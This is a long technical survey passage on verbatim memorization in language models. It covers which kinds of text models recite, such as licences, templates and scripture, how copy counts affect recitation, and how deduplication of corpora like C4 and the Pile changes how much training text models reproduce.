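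In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first found passages that the original model completed, many of them licences and other boilerplate. They then chose 1,000 memorized passages and substituted other text for every training sequence that contained one of them. They retrained the model on 210 billion tokens and ran nine other experiments in the same training run to save computation.

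The new model completed 74.4% of the 1,000 passages according to the main text, but the supplement gives only "above 60%". Both figures are well above the 40% in the first experiment. Boilerplate may partly explain the increase. One of the printed examples is an Apache licence header that begins with a 2013 copyright line, and removing that header from the corpus leaves others that differ only in the year. The corpus was also six times as large, so it probably contained more near-copies.

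Whether these models reproduced text that was absent from their training data depends on what counts as the same text. Cooper and colleagues count a near-duplicate of training text as part of the training data, because the model was trained on its content. By that definition, many of the removed passages were still in the training data.

### Near-copies or predictable wording

If a model still completes a passage after its exact copies are removed from the training data, it may have learned the wording from near-copies, or the passage may be so predictable that a model could complete it without having seen anything close to it.

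The planted passages support the first explanation, since the altered copies made the originals easier to detect than equally predictable text. Liu and colleagues also showed that altered copies alone can be enough for a model to reproduce a text exactly. They took a social media post too recent to be in the models' training data and created up to 2,000 versions, replacing random tokens in each. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the post word for word, although each token had a one-in-two chance of being replaced in any version. This training was far more concentrated than exposure to forty edited stories in a web corpus, but the result shows that a model can combine altered copies into a text that never appeared whole in its training data.

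The drop from 40% to 1% under stricter removal also suggests that most of the completions depended on overlapping text. But the 5-token rule removed about 31% of the corpus, which may also have made the model worse at continuing common phrases. The 10-token rule is a cleaner test because it removed less than 2% of the corpus, and it still reduced the completions.

To estimate how many completions were merely predictable, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on other parts of FineWeb-Edu. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each passage continued a pattern. By all three measures, the passages that survived stricter removal were more predictable. But the first two measures are weak evidence for boilerplate, because both comparison models may have seen the same text.

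Three further tests would separate the explanations more clearly:

- **Remove the whole group.** Researchers could remove a passage and all its near-copies, then train again. For comparison, they could train another model after removing the same amount of unrelated text of the same kind. If near-copies are responsible, completions should fall much more in the first model.
- **Use new templates.** A matched comparison with templates newer than the training data would show how much of the wording is merely predictable.
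- **Change the details.** A tester could put an invented surname into the genealogy template. If the model still names the right website, it has learned the fixed wording from other pages, since general knowledge of English would not supply that name. If it repeats the invented surname correctly, it has only copied it from the prompt.

For many templates, both explanations will be partly right. The model memorizes the fixed wording from many near-copies and infers the details from the prompt, so it can produce an exact match for a page that was not in its training data.

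## Which kinds of text models recite most

Licences, legal notices, web templates and scripture make up much of the text that researchers have found language models reciting. This doesn't show that models recite these kinds of text more readily than others, because most studies sort recited passages into types, and each type's share depends on how much of it the corpus contains and how the researchers searched. Only a few experiments compare different texts that appear the same number of times in the corpus, and their results are mixed.

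### Share and rate

The share of recited text that is boilerplate is easy to confuse with the rate at which a model recites the boilerplate in its training data. In these two made-up corpora, each with a million passages, the two figures point in opposite directions:

| Corpus | Type of text | Passages | Recited | Rate | Share of recited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Boilerplate | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 38% |
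| Web pages | Other | 980,000 | 9,800 | 1% | 62% |
| Code | Boilerplate | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1% | 82% |
| Code | Other | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 18% |

The model recites boilerplate from the web pages at 30 times the rate of other text, but boilerplate is so scarce there that it makes up only 38% of the recited text. For the code, boilerplate makes up 82% of the recited text, even though the model recites it at half the rate of other text.

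Each text type's share of recited passages shows what to expect when a model recites something. The claim that boilerplate is especially prone to memorization is about the rate of recitation, and measuring that rate requires also counting the passages the model did not recite.

The measured amount of recitation also depends on whether duplicates are counted separately. If a model recites a licence notice that appears 5,000 times in the corpus, a researcher can record one recited text or 5,000 recited passages.

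### What GPT-2 recited

The best-known sorting of recited text by type comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from the largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, and ranked them by six measures of how likely they were to contain memorized text. They read 1,800 samples from near the top of the rankings and found 604 distinct memorized passages, which they sorted by hand. These are some of the categories:

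| Type of text | Passages | Share of the 604 |
|---|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 | 18% |
| Log files and error reports | 79 | 13% |
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 | 9% |
| Promotional text | 45 | 7% |
| Contact details | 32 | 5% |
| Source code | 31 | 5% |
| Religious texts | 25 | 4% |
| Donald Trump's tweets and quotations | 12 | 2% |

These are all shares. The study gives no rates, because it doesn't report how much of each type GPT-2's training data contained.

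The mix of memorized text also depends heavily on how the researchers generated the samples. When GPT-2 started from only its start-of-document marker, 88 of the 191 memorized passages (46%) were general news. When it continued short snippets of web text, only 7 of 273 (3%) were, and log files were the largest group. These counts are rough, since the breakdown lists 86 log files for the second method alone and the overall table lists only 79, but the drop in news is far too large for sorting errors to explain.

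The counts probably understate how often GPT-2 generated boilerplate. Several hundred of the first 200,000 samples repeated the user guidelines of one streaming site, Vaughn Live, and the researchers removed such repeats before counting. Some of their rankings also favoured text that GPT-2 predicted much better than a smaller model or a compression program did, which ranked very common wording lower.

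News is the largest category, but many of its 109 passages are lists of headlines from one American site, The Hill, rather than news stories. Each list separates its headlines with vertical bars, starts with two words run together, such as "TrumpJesuit", and includes the words "MORE" and "ADVERTISEMENT" in capitals. The researchers suspect that these oddities helped GPT-2 memorize the lists. The news passages are therefore poor evidence that the model had memorized agency stories.

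### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, avoided the problem of searching by starting from a full list of memorized passages. The list covers the Pythia models, released in 2023, and includes every case in which a model given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence produced the next 32 exactly. The models had trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, but many passages still occurred in several documents. The team divided the memorized passages into three groups:

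- **Recitation** covers passages with at least six copies in the Pile.
- **Reconstruction** covers text that follows a simple pattern, either a short repeating sequence or numbers that rise in regular steps.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, which means passages with five copies or fewer and no such pattern.

Recitation accounts for most memorized passages at every model size. Recollection grows from 4.49% of them in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). The share of reconstruction barely changes, so even the smallest models are good at continuing simple patterns.

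The recited prose is mostly web page boilerplate, liturgy, licences and other legal text. The recited code is mostly standard web page code, much of it from popular page templates. This fits the idea that models mainly recite repeated text, but it again shows only what share of the recited text each kind makes up. The list also appears to have a separate entry for each training sequence, so one licence notice could fill many entries.

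The team then trained a statistical model for each group to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Extra copies raised the chance of memorization for passages with five or fewer copies, but made hardly any difference above that. Rare passages were less likely to be memorized if they contained rare tokens. In all three groups, Pythia tended to assign high probability to the continuations of memorized passages.

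The result for copies seems to conflict with the curve from Carlini and colleagues, which keeps rising up to about 900 copies. This is probably because the statistical model also includes Pythia's confidence in the continuation. Extra copies increase memorization by raising that confidence, so the number of copies predicts little more once the analysis accounts for it. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that a model has high confidence in continuations it has memorized.

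The findings on prompts are more useful but less consistent. In the statistical model, a surprising prompt made memorization more likely, except for simple patterns. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual opening often leads to only one continuation, so it identifies the passage. The "TrumpJesuit" opening is a good example. Yet they also report that predictable prompts make recitation more likely. Both findings could be true, because the statistical model holds other factors fixed, but the effect of the prompt on boilerplate remains uncertain.

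Recollection also includes boilerplate. Many of the examples are legal or liturgical passages, or code that follows a more complicated pattern than the test could detect. A Bible verse in a slightly different translation counts as rare because the search counted only exact copies. Near-copies do not seem to explain why models memorize rare passages, since those with more near-copies in the Pile were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. The team suggests that the models memorize the small differences between versions.

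### Licences and boilerplate code

Licences are the clearest case of boilerplate that models recite at length. The GPT-2 researchers extracted the full text of the MIT, Creative Commons and Project Gutenberg licences. But when GPT-2 recited source code, they could almost never recover the code's authorship notice or terms of use. The text of a licence has thousands of copies, while the line naming a file's author may have only a few and often sits in a separate file. A model can therefore recite a licence word for word and still print code without identifying the licence that covers it.

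Programmers also use "boilerplate" for the routine code that a software library requires them to write, such as the lines that open a file and read it. Minkov, in *Data Hound*, looked for this code in Java files that use any of eight common libraries, and found it in about a fifth of them. The table shows how often two models ranked the correct next token first. A method is a named block of code:

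| Model | Methods with boilerplate | Other methods in the same files | Methods in unrelated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 135 million parameters | 67.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 80.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |

The middle column makes this comparison better than most because code in the same file usually has the same programmer and purpose. In this comparison, methods with boilerplate are easier to predict, which could be due to memorization or to simpler code.

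Minkov also ran a prefix test, giving the models 64 tokens of a snippet and checking whether they reproduced the next 16 exactly. SmolLM did so for 3.3% of the snippets, StarCoder2 for 10.8%, and Mellum, the largest model at 4 billion parameters, for 23.9%. These figures don't show how often the models recite boilerplate, because the snippets came from methods that are, on average, only about 21% boilerplate, and Minkov did not compare them with snippets from other methods.

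Many of the exact completions may not be recitation. Minkov looked up 50 of each model's exact completions in an index of The Stack v2, a public code corpus that all three models had trained on. The index contained the whole snippet for 28 of SmolLM's completions, 22 of StarCoder2's and only 13 of Mellum's, even though Mellum had the most exact completions overall. The true figures are probably higher, because the index was out of date and Mellum had also trained on other data.

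Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, show how much a comparison model can change the measured rate of memorization. They gave OLMo 3 32B the openings of Python functions from a late stage of its training. The model reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but a version saved before that stage already reproduced 1.2%. The earlier version may have seen nearly identical code, or the functions may have been predictable boilerplate. The researchers kept only functions with meaningful logic, so a sample of ordinary code might contain a larger share of predictable text.

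### Templates

Template text can register as memorized even on pages that a model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues ran near-verbatim tests on Wikipedia pages newer than the model's training data and traced the very few matches they found. One page, created in January 2026, lists countries' submissions for the 98th Academy Awards and contains the same sentences as the lists for earlier years, going back to at least 2012. Other matches came from standard wording about Philippine provincial boards, NASCAR truck races and Norwegian constituencies.

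These examples suggest that models complete template wording more readily than ordinary encyclopedia prose. They don't show whether this is because the template is copied so often or because its wording is formulaic.

### Scripture, quotations and contact details

Scripture differs from other boilerplate because people copy it for its own sake and try to get every word right. The 25 religious passages extracted from GPT-2 include parts of the Bible and the Quran, and liturgy is one of the main types of prose that the Pythia models recite. Neither study compares scripture with other text that has as many copies.

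There is even less evidence on famous quotations. GPT-2's training data dates from a period when the 2016 US election was often in the news, and the 12 passages of Trump's words include both tweets and official remarks. Quotations like these can appear many times even when every article that contains them is different.

GPT-2 recited contact details in 32 examples. Half of the details belong to businesses, which often print an address and telephone number on every page of their site. The other half belong to private individuals, whose details may appear on only a few pages.

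The type of detail can also matter within a single document. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues inserted biographies built from a template, each with nine details such as a birthday, a university and an email address. The models memorized occupations, email addresses and random identification codes differently from the other details. All the details in a biography had the same number of copies, so copy count can't explain the difference.

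### Different texts with the same number of copies

The copyright-trap experiments directly test whether predictable text is easier to memorize. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid invented passages in public-domain books and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM. They used another model to sort the passages into ten levels of predictability. At each level, they planted passages of 25, 50 and 100 tokens between 1 and 1,000 times, so the number of copies didn't depend on how predictable a passage was.

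Membership inference could detect a passage well only if the training data contained many copies of it. Passages of 50 tokens with 100 copies were barely detectable, scoring about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Only passages of 100 tokens with 1,000 copies scored fairly high, averaging 0.75. Among these, the most predictable passages scored about 0.65 and the most surprising about 0.8. The correlation between surprise and score across the ten levels of surprise was 0.72.

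At first sight, this contradicts the idea that formulaic wording is easier to memorize. But the test detects how much training changed the model's predictions, and surprising text leaves more room for change. Suppose that training raises the probability of each correct token from 0.4 to 0.7 in a predictable 25-token passage, and from 0.01 to 0.2 in a surprising one. The surprising tokens have become 20 times as probable and the predictable ones less than twice as probable, so the surprising passage is easier to detect. The chances of sampling each whole passage after training are

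$$0.7^{25} \approx 0.0001 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2^{25} \approx 3 \times 10^{-18}.$$

Greedy decoding would print the predictable passage in full, while the surprising passage would almost never appear. Surprising text can therefore be easier to detect but harder for a model to recite. This would also fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that models usually memorize shuffled tokens less well.

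A model can recite even random, unpredictable text if the training data repeats it enough. GPT-2 reproduced an 87-character random string that occurred just ten times in its training data, all in one document.

The trap experiments also help interpret studies that use copies already on the web. Meeus and colleagues found that passages with more copies in the Pile tend to be more predictable. They conclude that this predictability also makes repeated passages easier to memorize, but in their own experiments, less predictable traps were easier to detect. The models they used to measure predictability may also have memorized the most common passages, which would make these passages look more predictable than they are.

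Popular books are the best evidence that models can recite text that isn't boilerplate. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, can print nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. A bestseller probably has many copies and excerpts online, so its text may have been repeated as often as a legal notice.

Hubble tests the effect of a book's popularity separately from the effect of its number of copies. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better, because other pages in the training data are more likely to discuss them. They took short passages from Project Gutenberg books with many downloads and from books with few, and inserted both into the training data at the same range of copy counts. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized the two groups about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular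 books. This suggests that models recite famous books mainly because the text itself occurs so often, though the experiment used older books and much smaller models than Llama 3.1 70B.

### News and agency copy

Repetition also matters within news. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examines a model that recommends articles by generating their headlines. The more often an article was the one to recommend in the training data, the more likely the model was to generate its headline word for word, with a correlation of 0.30. Differences between types of text can't explain this, because all the texts are headlines. But the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and headline length made almost no difference.

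Common news phrases account for only some of the overlap between model output and published articles. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after their training cutoff. The models reproduced more existing web text when writing about the earlier events. Stock phrases should be about as common in both sets of articles, so memorization probably explains much of the difference.

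Models memorize some news articles much better than others. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) reports that models had memorized the articles in the New York Times lawsuit better than a baseline sample of news. The newspaper presumably chose articles that models recited well, so the gap is weak evidence about its journalism as a whole. The study also found that text with many duplicates was easier to extract from the models.

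Veerbeek, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization or Lucky Guesses*, tested two older models, GPT-4 and mT5, on excerpts from thousands of Dutch news articles, including standard editorial text. They used survival analysis, which measures how long something lasts before it ends, in this case presumably how far a completion runs before it departs from the article. The models were significantly more likely to complete repeated phrases specific to one publication than a baseline from after their training would suggest.

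The comparison gives smaller publishers a way to detect training on their articles even if a model can't recite a whole one. It is also some of the best evidence on news boilerplate, because the baseline helps rule out lucky guesses. However, a newspaper may print the same standard phrases years later, which would raise the baseline and hide part of the effect. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the wording.

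None of these studies separates agency copy from other news. The closest evidence comes from the 400 small models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Reuters has more articles than any other site in the RealNews corpus, but their scores, which measure how much training on an article raises accuracy on it, are low on average. This may be because other sites carry the same stories, so removing one copy changes little, or because Reuters reports are easy to predict. But adding one Reuters story about archaeologists in Israel to the training data raised accuracy on it by 38 percentage points, compared with 17 for the AP story about Benedict XVI. The story about Israel probably had few other copies in the training data. Neither score measures how often a model would recite the story.

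Waight and colleagues come closer to measuring recitation of syndicated text by comparing phrases from Chinese state media with common web phrases. But the two sets differ in subject and style as well as in how they spread.

No published study appears to compare how often models recite news agency stories with how often they recite matched controls. The gap matters because agency stories were the largest group among the matching news articles that Metales and colleagues labelled. Even Hubble, which controls the number of copies, used Wikipedia passages about recent events as a substitute for news. A better test would be to plant new agency stories and unsyndicated local stories in a training corpus at the same randomly chosen copy counts, then compare how often the model recites each.

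## What happens when duplicates are removed before training

In the most direct experiment on deduplication, models trained on deduplicated web pages produced about a tenth as much copied text as a model trained on the original pages. In another family of models, those trained on deduplicated data copied almost as much as those trained on the original data, but they also made more passes over their training text.

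### Three models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a different version of C4: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed using MinHash, and one with repeated runs of at least 50 tokens removed using substring search. They trained each model for about two passes over its corpus.

Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. A token counted as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that appears word for word in the training data. After one pass through the training data, 1.926% of the tokens from the original model were copied, compared with 0.189% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138% for the one trained without repeated passages. Removing duplicates therefore reduced copying by factors of about 10 and 14.

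After a second pass, the original model's rate fell to 1.571%, while the other two models' rates rose to 0.264% and 0.168%, narrowing the reductions to about sixfold and ninefold. Each model came from a single training run, so some of this change may be chance.

Most of the copied text came from advertisements. One copied passage, a contractor's sales pitch, occurs 5,497 times in C4, though a few others occur only once or twice.

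The team also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of different kinds of document. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were copied after one pass:

| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Without near-duplicates | Without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
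| Held-out document with duplicates in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Held-out document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

The second row is the best evidence that the missing duplicates caused the reduction. For documents that never had duplicates, the copying rate stayed at 0.42% with near-duplicates removed. It should have fallen too if the smaller corpus or the changed mix of text had made the model less prone to copying in general. The rate in the last column is probably lower because only the substring search removes repeated passages inside otherwise unique documents.

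When prompted with text from duplicated training documents, the original model reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time, counting any output with an edit similarity above 0.8 as a match. The two models trained on deduplicated data also reproduced continuations more often for duplicated documents than for unique ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that eliminating this difference may require stricter deduplication.

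### Further tests of the same models

Two other teams tested models from this experiment. Their results show how the reduction depends on the test, but not whether new training runs would give the same result.

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts of 256 tokens from the original model and from the one trained without repeated passages. They counted the distinct 400-character passages in the output that also occur in the training data. The original model produced 1,427,212 such passages, and the model trained without repeats produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

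This reduction is larger than the one Lee and colleagues measured, probably because the two teams counted differently. The 400-character passages overlap, so long recitations add disproportionately to the count. A recited text of 1,000 characters contains 601 passages, while one of 400 characters contains only one. Reciting the same text again adds nothing, because each passage counts only once.

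Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell which outputs the models had copied. They took 25,000 copied and 25,000 new texts from each model and scored them with three membership inference methods, where 0.5 is chance:

| The method compares the model's predictions with | Original C4 | Without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| How well a compression program shrinks the text | 0.76 | 0.67 |
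| The model's predictions for the text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| A second language model's predictions | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication made copying much rarer, but an outsider with a second model could still identify the copied texts about as well as before. However, the models trained with and without deduplication copied different texts. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few texts copied by the model trained on deduplicated data are unusual in some way that makes them easier to identify.

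Carlini and colleagues ran the prefix test on all three models and sorted passages by how many copies the original C4 contained. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the original model completed 3.6%, while the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer.

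Their explanation is that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some duplicates, partly because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in several ways. If a method misses one copy in ten because of small differences in wording, a passage with 20 copies is left with two, which is rarely enough for a model to memorize it, while one with 500 copies is left with 50. The near-copies that Shilov and colleagues found around highly repeated text make this explanation plausible.

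Missed copies may not be the whole explanation, because cutting 500 copies to 50 should still reduce memorization somewhat. Some of the passages may be easy to predict, like the mostly blank ones in the same team's test of T5, which was also trained on C4. Testing a model trained on other data would have shown how many of the most repeated passages are easy to predict.

The lack of benefit above 100 copies is also hard to reconcile with the large reduction Lee and colleagues found for prompts from duplicated documents. Lee and colleagues sampled whole documents and counted any copied run of 50 tokens, whereas Carlini and colleagues sampled passages by copy count and required the model to produce the exact continuation. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody appears to have run both tests on the same passages.

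### Standard and deduplicated Pythia

The Pythia models come in eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, so they are well suited to checking the C4 result. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave both sets of models 32-token prefixes from the training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 tokens. The standard 12-billion-parameter model did so for 1.62% of its training sequences, and the models trained on deduplicated data scored only slightly lower than the standard ones.

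Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found no reduction at all. They prompted models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and looked for runs of 50 tokens that occur in existing web text:

| Parameters | Training corpus | Share of output that was copied | Distinct 50-token passages |
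|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Pile | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion | Deduplicated Pile | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion | Pile | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion | Deduplicated Pile | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

The deduplicated models copied slightly more at both sizes. Nasr and colleagues also estimated how many distinct passages each model would eventually copy if it kept generating text. That estimate was only 5% lower for the smaller deduplicated model and practically the same for the larger one.

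Biderman and colleagues suggest that extra passes over the data may have offset the benefit of deduplication. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the Pile has 300 billion tokens and the deduplicated version 207 billion, but every model trained for the same 143,000 updates. The deduplicated models therefore trained for about 1.45 passes over their corpus, compared with one for the standard models.

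The earlier finding that doubling the number of passes roughly triples how often a model generates training text gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the same rule applied here, the extra passes alone would multiply copying by

$$3^{\log_2 1.45} \approx 1.8.$$

Dividing the deduplicated models' rates by 1.8 puts them 30% to 40% below the standard models. This correction is very uncertain because the rule comes from a model with only 117 million parameters, and copying did not triple in any of the C4 models after their second pass. But the corrected reduction is still far smaller than the tenfold reduction for C4.

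The kind of repetition in the two corpora may explain more of the difference. C4's compilers had already removed repeated paragraphs, which left many near-identical template pages for MinHash to find. The Pile contains a lot of code, and MinHash keeps files that share only a licence notice. Some repeated passages survived in the deduplicated Pile. One group that Eichin and colleagues studied consists of passages that the deduplicated Pythia models reproduce verbatim and that still have more than five copies in that corpus.

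Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that partly overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of Pile passages than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Deduplication or the different mix of text could explain the gap, but the team couldn't tell which without access to OPT's training data.

### What else changed besides the duplicates

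Removing duplicates also makes a corpus smaller, so a developer has to either train for less time or repeat the remaining text. The C4 and Pile experiments handled this differently:

| Comparison | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without near-duplicates | 177.3 billion | 173.7 billion | 2% | About 2 | About 2 |
| C4 without repeated passages | 177.3 billion | 165.4 billion | 7% | About 2 | About 2 |
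| Pile without near-duplicates | 300 billion | 207 billion | 31% | 1 | 1.45 |

The C4 experiment comes close to isolating the effect of duplicates, because the number of passes over the data stayed the same and the corpus hardly shrank. The Pythia comparison shows the combined effect of removing duplicates and repeating the remaining text more often. A developer with a fixed amount of training to do and a limited supply of text faces the same combination.

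Deduplication also shrinks the corpus, so any text that keeps all its copies makes up a larger share of what remains. The Hubble experiments, in which Wei and colleagues compared two corpus sizes, suggest that this increases memorization. The effect should be negligible for C4 but more noticeable for the Pile, where the share of a template that the deduplication method cannot detect grows by about 45%.

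Deduplication can lower a model's measured memorization rate without changing what the model can recite. Biderman and colleagues report the share of each model's own training sequences that it completes. Suppose a corpus has a million sequences, 10,000 of which are the same licence notice, and a model trained on it can recite only that notice. The model scores 1%. Deduplication leaves one copy of the notice among 990,001 sequences, so a model trained on the new corpus scores 0.0001%, even if it recites the notice just as well. Scoring both models on the same list of distinct passages would avoid this.

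Results also depend on which corpus the researcher searches for matches. If the search covers only the deduplicated corpus, a recited passage isn't counted as memorized when all its exact copies were removed, even though the model may have learned it from near-copies. Nasr and colleagues say they looked up each model's output in its own training data, but the caption to their results names a combined collection of several web corpora. Searching the same collection for both Pythia versions would make them easier to compare.

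It is also unclear how many copies the substring method left in C4. Lee and colleagues describe removing a shared passage from one of the two documents containing it, which leaves one copy. Carlini and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, describe deleting every 50-token string that occurs more than once. The second description fits the corpus sizes better, because C4 shrank by nearly as much as the 7.18% of tokens in repeated runs. If the method deleted all the copies, the experiment compares many copies with none and doesn't show what happens when one remains.

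### Recent experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the C4 experiment by training the same model on an original and a deduplicated corpus and measuring how much training text each version reproduces verbatim. Recent tests of deduplication methods usually have other aims. For example, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives memorization as a reason to deduplicate, but it compares four combinations of methods on memory use, strictness and the detection of near-duplicates.

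In the two closest recent experiments, by Liu and colleagues and by Bordt and Pawelczyk, models retrained without certain passages still completed 40% or more of them. Both experiments are stricter tests than ordinary deduplication because they deleted every exact copy of a passage instead of keeping one.

The drop in completed passages, from 100% to 40%, probably overstates how much the removal achieved. The researchers selected passages that one particular model had completed, and any other model would fail on some of them by chance. Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked the passages across saved versions of the original model, which had trained on the unaltered text. The version used to select the passages completed more of them than any other version did. Some of the drop might therefore have occurred even if nothing had been removed. Training another model on the unaltered corpus from a different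 random starting point would show how much.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also replaced the removed text with other training text, which kept the total amount of training the same. A better test of deduplication could combine this with the C4 design. Researchers would replace each duplicate with new text of the same kind, train several models on each version of the corpus, and test them on the same passages. These should include news agency stories and licence notices, because no existing comparison reports separate results for them.

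### Effects on model quality

Lee and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

To see how much perplexity varies by chance, they also trained nine smaller models with 110 million parameters, three on each version of C4. On held-out C4 pages without duplicates, all three groups of models had similar perplexity. On held-out pages with duplicates in the original training data, the models trained on deduplicated data had significantly higher perplexity. Less memorization would be expected to have this effect, since the models trained on the original data had already seen nearly the same pages.

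Deduplication sometimes helped on text outside C4. On Wikipedia, the large model trained without repeated passages had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the original model, while the small models varied by only about 1 point between runs. Across all tests, the team found improvements of up to 10% and no general loss of quality. Removing near-duplicates also cut the large model's training time from about 131 hours to 126.

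Duplicates in the held-out data can hide these benefits. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on LM1B, has a perplexity of 10.11 on held-out sentences with near-duplicates in the training data and 23.58 on unique ones. A developer who uses such a test to choose between models will favour those that have memorized more.

Other researchers have studied quality by adding repetition instead of removing it. Wei and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which performance fell considerably once repeated data made up more than 3% of the corpus. According to Kandpal and colleagues, only intermediate amounts of repetition were harmful in that experiment, perhaps because the model could memorize the repeated text but used up much of its capacity doing so. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticizes the earlier experiment for training every model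 on 300 billion tokens, which was too little for the large models and far too much for the small ones. Its own experiments measure the harm from exact repeats of whole documents, so they don't cover near-copies or templates.

Perplexity also doesn't measure some possible drawbacks of deduplication. Lee and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memorized facts, such as answering questions without looking anything up. They also point out that attribution text is often repeated across documents. Removing repeated passages can delete the attribution but leave the material it refers to, so the model learns the content without its source.

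## Choosing how much to deduplicate and what else to do

A developer who wants to limit memorization should look for repeated passages as well as repeated documents, search the whole corpus at once, and train on only a few copies of each passage. Most open corpora are deduplicated less thoroughly than this because their builders choose settings by benchmark scores and cost. Some copies go undetected by every method, so a developer may also need measures during training, after it, or when the model produces output.

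### Documents, paragraphs or passages

Removing whole documents takes little compute and leaves every remaining page intact. It works well for pages made from a template. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* found MinHash especially good at catching licence pages that differ only in the names.

Removing near-duplicate documents doesn't remove passages shared by otherwise different pages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus, split the rest into lines and counted how often each line occurred. Only 54% of the remaining text was in lines that occurred once, and 11% was in lines that occurred more than 20 times. Most of the lines in that second group were templates, menus, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements. Lowering the similarity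 threshold for documents would remove more of them, but it would also discard pages with plenty of text of their own.

Paragraph matching hashes each line or paragraph and counts how often each hash appears in the corpus, so changing one word prevents a match. In tests reported in *LSHBloom* (2024), a paragraph method from the Dolma corpus found fewer than 40% of the duplicates. Methods that match short word sequences found more, but they also flagged more text that wasn't duplicated. Wang and colleagues replace every number with a placeholder before hashing, so notices that differ only in a date or price match, but a changed city name still prevents a match.

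Substring search finds a repeated passage wherever it starts, but cutting passages out can leave a page in fragments. *Olmo 3* therefore also removes short leftovers between repeated stretches. Wang and colleagues delete a run of repeated lines only if it totals at least 100 characters, and they never split a block of code. These limits keep pages readable, but they also leave a 60-character copyright line between two unique paragraphs in place, even if it appears on a million pages.

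The minimum length matters for the same reason. The Olmo pipeline looks for repeats of at least 500 bytes. The 61-word wedding sentence from C4 is probably about 370 bytes, so this search would miss it unless the text around it was repeated too. The 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used would catch it.

### Within one crawl or across all of them

Penedo and colleagues got higher benchmark scores by removing near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot separately than by removing them across all 96 snapshots, though they had expected the most thorough deduplication to give the best model. They compared models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from one version of FineWeb. Deduplicating across all snapshots hardly improved scores over no deduplication, while deduplicating within each snapshot matched the scores of RefinedWeb.

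To find out why, they looked at one snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, since good pages tend to stay online, appear in later crawls and so get removed as duplicates.

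Most of the benefit seems to come from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicates, and removing groups of fewer than about 100 may do harm. To reduce memorization, however, groups of 16 to 100 copies are worth removing, because recitation became measurable in that range in several experiments. If each of the 96 snapshots is deduplicated separately, a page that stayed online throughout could keep one copy in each.

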